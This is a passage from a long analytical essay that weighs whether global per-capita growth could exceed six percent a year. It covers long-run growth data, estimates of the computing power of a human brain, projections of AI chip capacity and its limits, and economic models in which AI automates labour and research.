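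Roodman reasonably objects that standard growth models produce steady growth mainly because economists build it in, by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed remarkably even. Economists can explain the ancient acceleration more easily than the modern steadiness. That is a good reason not to assume growth must stay at two percent, but it gives no reason to expect growth of six percent.

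### Guesses, jumps and a steady century

Most of the early data are informed guesses. Roodman uses error ranges of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 25 percent for 1700 and 1 percent for 2000. The published series also aren't independent checks on one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that several later population histories, including one by the economist Michael Kremer that much of this literature uses, mostly splice together the same few datasets.

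Some of the guesses in the long-run data are poor. One of Hanson's two prehistoric figures, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but when Roodman multiplied that paper's population density by its land area, he got 9.65 million. Roodman's own series assumes that before 1500 income per person rose and fell with population between a few fixed dates. It therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

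Errors of this kind barely move Roodman's date. Raising or lowering the figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, shifts it only to 2043 or 2050. But the test adjusts the whole series smoothly, so it cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

Roodman's other tests suggest that growth came in jumps. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. If the model were right, the surprises would be scattered at random. Hanson's modes fit more closely, with an average error under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best smooth curve he tried, but they have more adjustable numbers, which always improves a fit. In the comments on the forum post *Does economic history point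 toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that hardly anyone, Hanson included, had measured fit systematically.

If growth did come in jumps, the next one is very hard to forecast, because there are only two or three to learn from. An Econlib reader imagined an economist in 1504 who was excited about the printing press. The press transformed communication, but productivity did not leap until more than three centuries later.

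The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, accepts that growth accelerated a great deal, whether smoothly or in a step. This is clear even without ancient statistics. If growth had always been two percent a year, a country with an income of $2,000 a person in 1870 would have had $38 a person in 1670, and everyone would have starved. But Jones rejects the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could rise tenfold again. If the ancient rate was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The absolute gain is about three percentage points in each case.

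Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. That is a fair defence of the possibility, but it does not show when such growth might happen or how likely it is. How large a jump six percent would be depends heavily on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Frontier growth per person has risen from about zero to two percent. Reaching six percent would triple that rate, which seems modest compared with earlier accelerations, but it would add four percentage points, twice the total increase so far.

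The best-measured part of the record gives the least support to acceleration. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) describes a US trend of 1.9 to 2 percent a year that held through two world wars, the collapse of the postwar currency system in 1973 and several financial crashes. Any theory in which growth rates keep rising with the size of the economy needs an explanation for why they did not rise in the richest large country during a century when its economy expanded enormously.

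### Forecasting from the last century alone

Statisticians can avoid the ancient data by using only the period with decent national accounts. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (2019), Müller, Stock and Watson did this for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They removed booms and recessions by filtering out swings shorter than about fifteen years, then modelled each country's income as a shared world trend plus a national gap that changes very slowly. The trend's growth rate can rise or fall for decades at a time.

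The typical country in the data grew 2.1 percent a year. Income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose ninefold over the period. At six percent a year, the same rise would take 38 years.

The published version of *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) still reports very wide uncertainty about incomes a hundred years ahead. This gives the six percent claim less support than it might seem to, because small differences in growth produce a huge range of incomes over a century. Growth of one percent a year multiplies income by 2.7, three percent by 19, and six percent by about 340. However, the model uses data only from 1900 to 2017, a period with nothing like the industrial revolution, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a change on that scale is.

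### Countries that have grown at six percent

Taiwan, South Korea and China each sustained per-capita growth of six percent a year for about thirty years, largely by catching up with richer countries and moving workers from farms into factories. Such growth was hardly possible in the eighteenth century. Bahner pointed out at Econlib that the richest countries then produced only $1,000 to $2,000 per person, so a country at $300 could become at most a few times richer before it ran out of others to copy. By 2004 the richest countries produced more than a hundred times that $300.

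Catch-up growth slows as a country approaches the frontier. A country that grows at six percent a year while the frontier grows at two percent closes a fourfold gap in 36 years, and then depends on innovation for further growth, as frontier countries do. Most spells of rapid growth end much sooner; Pritchett and Summers find that the typical one lasts nine years. Many poor countries never start catching up. Müller and colleagues calculate that if countries keep moving through the income distribution at the rates seen between 1960 and 2017, one in the poorest quarter has more than a 75 percent chance of still being in the poorer half after 280 years.

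Jones doubts that any society could replace its equipment, firms and skills fast enough for 30 percent growth, or that people with a stake in the old ones, such as airline owners and pilots, would let it. Three economies have managed that kind of upheaval at six percent growth for a generation, though all three began far behind the frontier.

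## Counting machine brain-equivalents

Bahner proposed counting computers as extra workers and predicted that they would add one million brain-equivalents in 2015, one billion by 2025, one trillion by 2033 and one quadrillion by 2040. The first million would be too few to notice, the billion "should definitely be noticeable", and the trillion would bring faster growth than anyone had ever observed.

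Checking this count requires knowing how many operations per second the world's computers can perform and how many it takes to match a human brain. Analysts know the world's computing capacity to within a factor of about two, but serious estimates of what it takes to match a brain differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### How much a brain computes

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and detects edges and movement at each point. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,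 which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked the estimate for a brain against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equal to about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of a brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

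Kurzweil's 2001 essay counts connections between neurons instead. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 (20 million billion) calculations a second. This assumes every connection is calculating all the time.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, compares four methods and draws on consultations with more than thirty experts. The method Carlsmith trusts most also counts signals between neurons, but with much lower firing rates. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and an average neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, or 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations a second if each signal takes 1 to 100 operations. The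 range assumes that these operations also cover learning and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little. Kurzweil's figure falls within this range because allowing up to 100 operations per signal offsets the lower firing rates.

Carlsmith also reworked the retina method and got a far wider range. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also does things like anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from retina to brain is also uncertain, ranging from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaled up, Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20.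 Carlsmith treats the higher result as only weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature. The fourth method, which infers computation from how much information moves around the brain, gets only a brief discussion.

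Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. This is a weaker claim than saying that a computer of a given speed is equivalent to a brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, though a better design might need far fewer, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals.

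### Bahner's count and the chips

*AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks sales of the specialised chips that run AI. It converts them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing how many 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second at its peak. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 per second, twice Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running by then.

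Sixteen million H100s can perform 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second. Dividing by 10^15 gives 32 million brain-equivalents, fewer than the population of Canada.

Bahner forecast yearly additions rather than the total. The stock of chips tripled in 2025, so that year's sales added about 13 million H100-equivalents. On Carlsmith's central estimate, these were about 27 million brain-equivalents, less than 3 percent of the billion Bahner forecast. On Kurzweil's figure, they were about 1.3 million, close to what Bahner expected for 2015. The forecast is right only if the computing power needed to match a brain is near the low end of Carlsmith's range. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, while Bahner's forecast was for computers in general, so the true shortfall is somewhat smaller.

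Bahner's forecast was more accurate about the rate of growth. It implies that annual additions of brain-equivalents double about every ten months between 2025 and 2033. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that growth continued, additions on Carlsmith's central estimate would reach a billion a year in 2029 and a trillion a year in 2037, each about four years later than Bahner forecast.

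### When the count passes the human population

The time until machine brain-equivalents outnumber people is

*d* × log₂(*P* × *b* / *C*)

where *d* is the doubling time of computing capacity, *P* is the human population, *b* is the number of operations a second per brain and *C* is the capacity now running.

With a population of 8.5 billion and Carlsmith's central estimate, capacity must grow about 270-fold from its level at the end of 2025, or eight doublings, for machine brain-equivalents to match the number of people. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it has doubled every seven months. At that pace, eight doublings would take four years and eight months, and machine brain-equivalents would match the population in late 2030.

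A tenfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by about two years. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as Carlsmith estimates, the crossing comes in 2032 instead of 2030. If it takes 10^21 operations a second, the crossing comes in 2042. But capacity would have to grow about 270-million-fold by then, so the assumption of steady doubling matters more than the brain estimate.

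Chips also sit idle much of the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that about 20 percent of China's AI chips are in use at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs. If that were true everywhere, the crossing would come about sixteen months later. But someone with a forty-hour job works only 24 percent of the week, so the correction roughly cancels out when the comparison is with workers.

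### Limits on chips, power and money

The seven-month figure may already be out of date. It measures growth in the total stock since 2022, including a surge in 2023 after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. If additions now double every nine months, growth in the stock will slow until it also doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, also uses nine-month doubling to project that the number of chips will rise tenfold, to about 200 million, by the end of 2028.

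The tightest limit on making more AI chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, therefore projected chip production through 2027 from expected memory shipments. They warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use.

Electricity could become a harder limit. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so each needed about 1.1 kilowatts. Matching the human population on Carlsmith's central estimate would take about 4.25 billion H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, they would draw 4.7 terawatts, more than the roughly 3.5 terawatts the world's power stations now generate on average. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven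 months and its power capacity every ten, which implies about 40 percent more computing per watt each year. If that continued to 2030, the machines would need about 0.9 terawatts, still a quarter of the world's present supply.

Money is probably the most important limit. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, nearly 1 percent of gross world product. Epoch AI estimates that chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending would have to almost double every year for the capacity added annually to keep growing 2.5-fold. By 2031 it would reach about a quarter of today's gross world product, roughly what the world now invests in everything. Chips improved faster than usual in 2025, when the biggest technology companies spent 70 percent more and the capacity added grew 2.7-fold. Even if chips kept improving that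 fast, spending would reach about a tenth of today's gross world product in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that growth at the recent pace can continue only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. A forecast of the crossing for the early 2030s therefore partly assumes the economic acceleration that the machines are supposed to cause.

Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Five of the largest American technology companies invested $230 billion in the third quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But four of the five invested more cash than their operations brought in, so they had begun to borrow and sell shares. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round, though it had hoped for $30 billion.

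The last column of the table shows a scenario with a sharp slowdown. Running capacity triples in both 2026 and 2027, then spending stays flat while chips keep improving by 30 percent a year. If no chips wear out, capacity still almost doubles in 2028, but its annual growth then falls towards 30 percent.

| Operations a second per brain | Brain-equivalents running at the end of 2025 | Crossing if capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Spending flat after 2027 |
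|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 3.2 billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 320 million | 2028 | 2029 | About 2030 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 32 million | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 1.6 million | 2033 | 2035 | 2048 |
| 10^17 (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 320,000 | 2034 | 2037 | About 2055 |

The brain estimate matters much more if spending stays flat. Capacity then grows only 30 percent a year, so a tenfold error in the estimate moves the crossing date by almost nine years instead of two. Under Carlsmith's central estimate, the crossing comes before the 2034 deadline for fast growth to begin if capacity doubles every nine months, but three years after that deadline if spending stays flat.

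### Computing power is not work

The main objection to all these dates is that they don't show what the machines can do. Moravec expected that computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. By his own figure, $1,000 did buy enough computing by 2023, but there were still no humanlike robots. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that the machines would need suitable software and argued separately that it would come. A count of brain-equivalents also includes only the computing needed to run an AI system, and Carlsmith says that developers need far more to train one. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games to teach itself the board game Go.

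The count also misses improvements in software. Because it uses a fixed number of operations per brain, an H100 has counted as two brain-equivalents since it went on sale, although the models it can run have become much more capable. The computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as additions of new chips have grown.

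The objection was decisive against the forecasts for the 2010s, but by late 2026 it was much weaker for work done at a computer. An OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In his introduction to Naam in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Noah Smith notes that many people credit a large group of AI agents working in parallel. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Understanding AI reports that AI was already having a big effect on mathematics, physics and cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's coding agent accounted for 63 percent of the text that the company's business customers processed, although only 17 percent of their users had adopted it.

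These successes are concentrated in work where a computer can check the result, such as proofs and programs, so they do not show that a brain-equivalent can now replace an average worker. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which mainly help improve AI itself, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy, and warn that narrow abilities could improve much faster than broad ones. Much human work is also physical, and a data centre with a million brain-equivalents still cannot fix a roof or lift a patient out of bed.

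Revenue is a rough measure of how far computing power has turned into paid work. In October 2026, AI revenue was running at $345 billion a year, and about 70 million brain-equivalents were probably in operation, on Carlsmith's central estimate. That is about $5,000 a year for each. Many of them were training models or choosing which advertisements to show. If only a fifth served paying customers, revenue for each of those was about $25,000, a plausible wage in many countries but well below the pay of the programmers and analysts whose work they do. Revenue can also understate the value of the work, especially when companies compete by cutting prices.

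### Counting agents and tasks instead

A more direct method is to count how many AI agents the hardware can run at once. Li and Bye did this for chips made from 2025 through 2027, multiplying the projected number of chips by the number of agents each can serve. If the agents used today's most capable models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of them. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

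The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. By that measure, machine workers could roughly match the human population once the chips made by the end of 2027 are running.

If capacity triples in both 2026 and 2027, Carlsmith's central estimate gives nearly 300 million brain-equivalents at the end of 2027. Li and Bye's count for the most capable models is of the same order, which is some reassurance that 10^15 operations a second is a reasonable estimate of the computing a machine worker needs. But the choice of model changes the count more than tenfold. Like brain-equivalents, agents are not a fixed unit, because an agent that uses little computing may fail at jobs that one using more can finish.

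Agent counts capture limits that operation counts miss. A working agent keeps a long record of its task in memory, so a chip's memory speed matters as well as its arithmetic speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculates from chip specifications that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. When Epoch AI tested one of Nvidia's newest chips with a real model, the chip ran at about half the calculated speed, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the latest change of chip generation raised capacity per chip eightfold and the next should raise it only about 2.2-fold. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays real coding jobs, rather than relying on specifications, to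 measure how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

Counting completed tasks gives still faster growth. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance on graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions falls about 13-fold a year. By comparison, what a dollar of chips can do improves by 30 percent a year. The estimate covers only tasks that models can already do, so it doesn't show when they will manage the tasks they still fail. Whether growth could exceed six percent depends more on the range of jobs machines can finish than on how many exam questions they can answer for a dollar.

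Even a count of capable agents may overstate the extra work they do. Naam argues that running many agents in parallel gets through separate problems faster but adds much less to their ability to solve hard ones, and that this smaller gain shrinks quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them can fail at a problem for the same reason. This matters most in research, where a hard problem may need an idea that none of the copies has. It matters less for routine work such as processing insurance claims, where a thousand agents can handle a thousand separate claims, as long as there are enough claims to process.

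## Growth models in which machines replace workers and researchers

Forecasting growth from a count of machine workers requires a formula for how much extra workers add to output. Bahner suggested using the standard growth model and treating brain-equivalents as people. On that assumption, growth easily passes six percent a year and soon far exceeds it. The forecast depends much more on this assumption than on the number of machines.

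### Adding machines to the workforce

With machine workers included, the production function is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.35 × (*L* + *M*)^0.65

where *L* is the number of human workers, *M* is the number of machine workers, and the two together are effective labour. Output then grows at roughly the growth rate of technology, plus 0.35 times the growth rate of capital, plus 0.65 times the growth rate of effective labour.

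For per-capita GDP to grow by six percent a year, total GDP must grow by 6.9 percent. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and capital grows by 3 percent, they contribute 1 and 1.05 percentage points of that growth. Labour must supply the other 4.85 points, so effective labour must grow by about 7.5 percent a year. Capital would probably grow faster than 3 percent, because a new factory earns more when there are plenty of workers to run it. If capital grows as fast as output, effective labour needs to grow by only about 5.4 percent a year.

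Over ten years, 5.4 percent annual growth multiplies effective labour by 1.7, and 7.5 percent roughly doubles it. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If their number rises by 0.9 percent a year, the lower growth rate would require about 2.1 billion machine workers by the end of the decade, and the higher rate 3.5 billion. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, the world would have enough to match 3.5 billion human brains around the end of 2030, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power.

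The formula gives fast growth well before that. If the number of machine workers rises 2.5-fold a year, annual output growth reaches 6.9 percent when they equal about 5 percent of the human workforce, which on the same estimate would happen in the second half of 2027. When there are as many machine workers as human ones, output rises by nearly half in a single year, even with capital growing at only 3 percent.

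Those dates are hard to believe, mainly because each brain-equivalent brought in only about $5,000 a year in October 2026, while an average worker adds roughly $20,000 in this formula. But counting each brain-equivalent as a quarter of a worker delays the dates by only two doublings, or eighteen months, and counting it as a hundredth of a worker delays them by about five years.

Changing how well machines replace people has a much larger effect. The term *L* + *M* treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a person in every job. If machines instead do a fifth of the world's work, by value, at the start of the decade, and the elasticity of substitution between machine work and human work is 0.5, then adding any number of machines can raise effective labour by at most 25 percent. Together with growth in the human workforce, effective labour would rise at most 1.4-fold over the decade, short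 of the 1.7-fold rise that the claim requires.

### Hanson's model of 2001

Hanson published a fuller version of this idea in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), before Bahner made his forecasts. Hanson asks how machines could help human workers for two centuries and then start to replace them. In his model, computers get cheaper and investors build whatever is profitable, so there is no particular date on which machine intelligence is invented.

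At first, a machine able to replace a person costs far more than the person's wages, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Because each job is worth more when the other jobs are done well, cheap computing makes human workers more valuable. Eventually machine workers become cheap enough to earn back their cost. Investors can then add them as fast as the economy can use them, while the human population still grows slowly.

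Growth in the model follows

*g* = (*q* + *h* × *n* + *m* × *d*) / (0.5 − *m*)

where *q* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is population growth and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights *h* and *m* measure how much output depends on human work and on machines. The 0.5 reflects ordinary capital, which has a weight of one half. Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 35 percent.

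Before machines replace human workers, human work has a weight of 0.25 and computers have 0.02, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Once machines do all the human work, their weight is 0.27 and growth is 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months. (The 45 percent is continuously compounded, equal to about 57 percent a year.) Growth rises for two reasons. Labour used to grow with the population, but now it becomes cheaper as fast as computers do. People can also buy labour with output, so more output leads to more labour, which makes the denominator in the growth formula smaller.

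The model's growth rate falls only a little if computers improve more slowly. Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar at 30 percent, and if computer prices fell only that fast, the model would give 35 percent growth. Growth would still reach the 6.9 percent required by the claim if computer prices fell by only 2 percent a year, provided that machines had taken over all human work.

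Growth could be rapid even if machines did not take over all human work. In one variation of the model, people still want some services from a human, perhaps for status, and human work keeps a weight of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. With Hanson's original rate of price decline and today's population growth, total growth reaches 6.9 percent when only about an eighth of labour's weight has passed to machines. In this model, growth reaches six percent while people still do most of the work.

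Two more elaborate versions give similar results. In one, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The other adds education and training as a separate form of capital.

All three versions assume that plenty of cheap machine work in some jobs can largely make up for scarce human work in others. If it cannot, bottleneck tasks make the growth rates much lower. Hanson also defended the 45 percent as plausible by citing a projection from historical data that the world economy would be doubling every one to two years from around 2025. That has not happened, which is evidence against the projection, but the growth model doesn't depend on the projection.

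### Wages when machines can do the job

In Hanson's model, wages rise in step with output per person, as they broadly have since the industrial revolution, until machines become cheap enough to replace people. Employers then will not pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, by half every two years. Hanson notes that wages could drop below what a person needs to live on.

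Per-capita GDP would rise rapidly at the same time, because the machines would add to output without adding to the population. If people kept a constant share of the world's capital, their average income would grow quickly even as their wages disappeared. People who owned no capital would get none of this income unless someone gave them a share. The six percent claim is about the average, so it could come true even if most people became poorer.

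Wages do much better if some jobs stay exclusively human. In the version where human work keeps a weight of 0.05, wages are a fixed share of output. That share is a fifth of what it was before, but output grows so fast that wages would pass their old level after about five and a half years. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the models of full automation, also conclude that wages could rise or fall, because output would grow explosively while labour's share of it collapsed. They find that the outcome depends on the returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and whether new technology favours people or machines.

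### Machines that do research

Machines can raise output by making goods, even if nobody learns anything new, and they would also improve technology if they did research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is a more dependable source of fast growth than automating research. If machines did all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would add to this rise, but might not cause it alone.

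Economists usually describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's work of 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is above zero, because ideas get harder to find.

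Technology grows at a steady rate only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. It then grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles.

The best-known measurements of research productivity, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), show it falling sharply everywhere they looked. For the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes from the same work an estimate of 0.32 for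 the returns to research effort in the US economy, which means that ten doublings of research effort would yield about three doublings of technology.

These numbers also imply how much research six percent growth would require without machine workers in factories and offices. Income per person would have to grow about three times as fast as it does now, so research effort would first have to triple, and then double every four and a half years instead of every thirteen. After ten years it would be about fourteen times today's level, or more if duplication is a serious problem.

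Human researchers could not multiply that fast, but AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. If machines could fully replace researchers, a fourteenfold increase would be well within reach, even with returns of only 0.32. Ordinary spending on chips would supply the extra researchers, so the machines would not have to improve themselves. Full replacement is the hard part, because adding researchers does not shorten a drug trial or a test of a new alloy.

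### Davidson's feedback loop and the three drivers

Davidson argues that advanced AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas, output and population that broke down around 1880. Labour then stopped being what Davidson calls "accumulable", meaning that more output no longer led to more labour. AI systems that could do people's work would make labour accumulable again, because extra output could be spent on building more of them. Growth could then accelerate as it did before 1880.

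Davidson finds that most models built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also give explosive growth when capital can replace labour very effectively. He argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase in the growth rate. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

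Their own paper separates three drivers of explosive growth, which rest on quite different assumptions.

**Increasing returns.** Suppose AI has replaced all human labour, so that people can build every input to production. Doubling all the factories and machine workers would presumably double output, since a firm can copy what it already does. Some of the extra output goes into research, which raises output further, so output more than doubles and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates even if copying alone less than doubles output. With returns to research of 0.32, the exponent on factories and machine workers together can be as low as 0.68, which means that doubling them alone raises output by only 60 percent.

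**A fast-growing workforce.** The second driver needs no new ideas, only machine workers that are cheap enough to build. An economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output can then expand its workforce very quickly. With a saving rate of 20 percent, output grows by 30 percent a year if a machine that does the work of an average US worker costs no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu got almost exactly that cost from 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. Their estimate makes the very large assumption that software is as efficient as a brain. Delays of a few years between investment and output make little difference to the result.

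A machine worker can cost much more if the target is 6 percent growth instead of 30 percent. The published calculation treats depreciation as negligible, which is reasonable at 30 percent growth but not at 7 percent. If chips lose 20 percent of their value each year and other capital loses 5 percent, a machine worker has to cost less than about $8,500 for 30 percent growth and less than about $25,000 for 6.9 percent.

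**A burst of automation.** If machines take over many tasks within a few years, output rises quickly during those years, and growth may slow afterwards. Even a temporary burst could be enough to reach the six percent threshold. If ordinary growth continued at two percent a year, an additional one-time gain of about 47 percent, spread over ten years, would raise average annual growth for the decade to six percent.

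Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that number, because it comes from applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

The second driver also depends on people being willing to invest. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) puts the required real return on investment at about 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be much richer later need a high return to save now. Growth of 6 percent would therefore require returns of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent when incomes grow at 2 percent.

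Hanson argued that very few technologies could raise returns that much. Investors compete to be first, so they start promising projects as soon as they are barely worthwhile, which uses up much of the extra profit. A technology that greatly improves only a few kinds of project may therefore leave growth unchanged. To raise growth, it has to improve even the worst project that investors still fund. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly, but machines that could do most jobs would be an unusually strong candidate because almost every project needs labour.

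### Can AI research speed itself up?

In the economy as a whole, returns to research effort are far below one, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research raises productivity by much less than a doubling. Returns may be higher in AI software, where progress has been very fast and where better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If returns there exceed one, the automated workforce grows by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of the software's efficiency comes sooner than the last. If they are below one, each doubling takes longer than the last.

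*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. If returns stayed at those levels after full automation and no other limit appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates use limited historical data, and the paper lists several constraints that could slow the process: experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more.

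AI companies are moving quickly towards fully automating their research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close this partly automated process is to sustaining itself. They measured AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They calculated a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speedups that AI engineers report. The process was therefore not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting closer. The 9 percent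 figure is rough, and engineers' reports may be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the usual practice of adding up all research effort as one quantity, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, research is limited by the tasks it cannot do. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to be spread over more and more of them.

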